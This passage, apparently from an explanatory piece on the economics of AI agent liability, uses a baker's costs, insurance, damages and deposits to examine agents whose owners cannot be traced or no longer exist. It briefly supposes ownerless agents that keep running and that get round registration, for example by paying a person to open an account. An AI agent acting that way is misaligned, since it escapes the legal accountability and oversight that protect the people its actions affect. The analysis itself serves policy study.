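All these calculations assume somebody knows the risks. The baker can compare €1,500 with €2,000 only if she knows that the check cuts the chance of a loss from 10% to 5%. Insurers estimate these odds for cars from millions of past accidents, but no comparable record exists for AI agents in ordinary businesses. A company that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if it can pay for all the harm it causes.

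The models also assume that the decision-maker is the one who loses money. *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, an essay by soniafpearson, considers agents that nobody can trace to a person or company. It uses the term "the incidence problem" for the gap between whatever makes a decision and whatever bears the consequences. Each decision comes from a combination of a model, a program and stored information, which may have changed by the time a court seizes the account. Money can influence such an agent only if the agent keeps a stable identity, its goals make money useful to it and a court can reach its assets.

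The essay argues that money would matter even to an agent with no interest in wealth, because every agent needs computing power. But it also describes a problem with capital requirements for ownerless agents. An agent that must deposit money before registering must already have operated unregistered to get it, unless somebody lends it the money. The agent could also pay a person to open an account for it. Registration would therefore mainly reach agents that were already fairly law-abiding.

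In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish an agent or owner that cannot pay from one that nobody finds. Economists had called both "judgment-proof". Suppose the baker can pay the full €40,000, but there is a 50% chance that her rival will discover who ran the agent. The check then saves her only €1,000 a year in expected damages, so she skips it. A court could restore the incentive by doubling the damages whenever it identifies an owner. Higher damages would have no effect on an agent with €5,000, which already stands to lose everything.

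If the bakery closes and its agent keeps running, no owner is left to take the €1,500 into account. Insurance would lapse once nobody renewed it. Liability would still give the developer a reason to build safer models, unless the model was free and the developer had no money either. If the bakery had paid a €5,000 deposit when it launched the agent, refundable only once the agent was shut down, whoever wound up the bakery would have had a reason to find the agent and shut it down. But somebody who launches an agent in secret, under a false name, will not pay a deposit.
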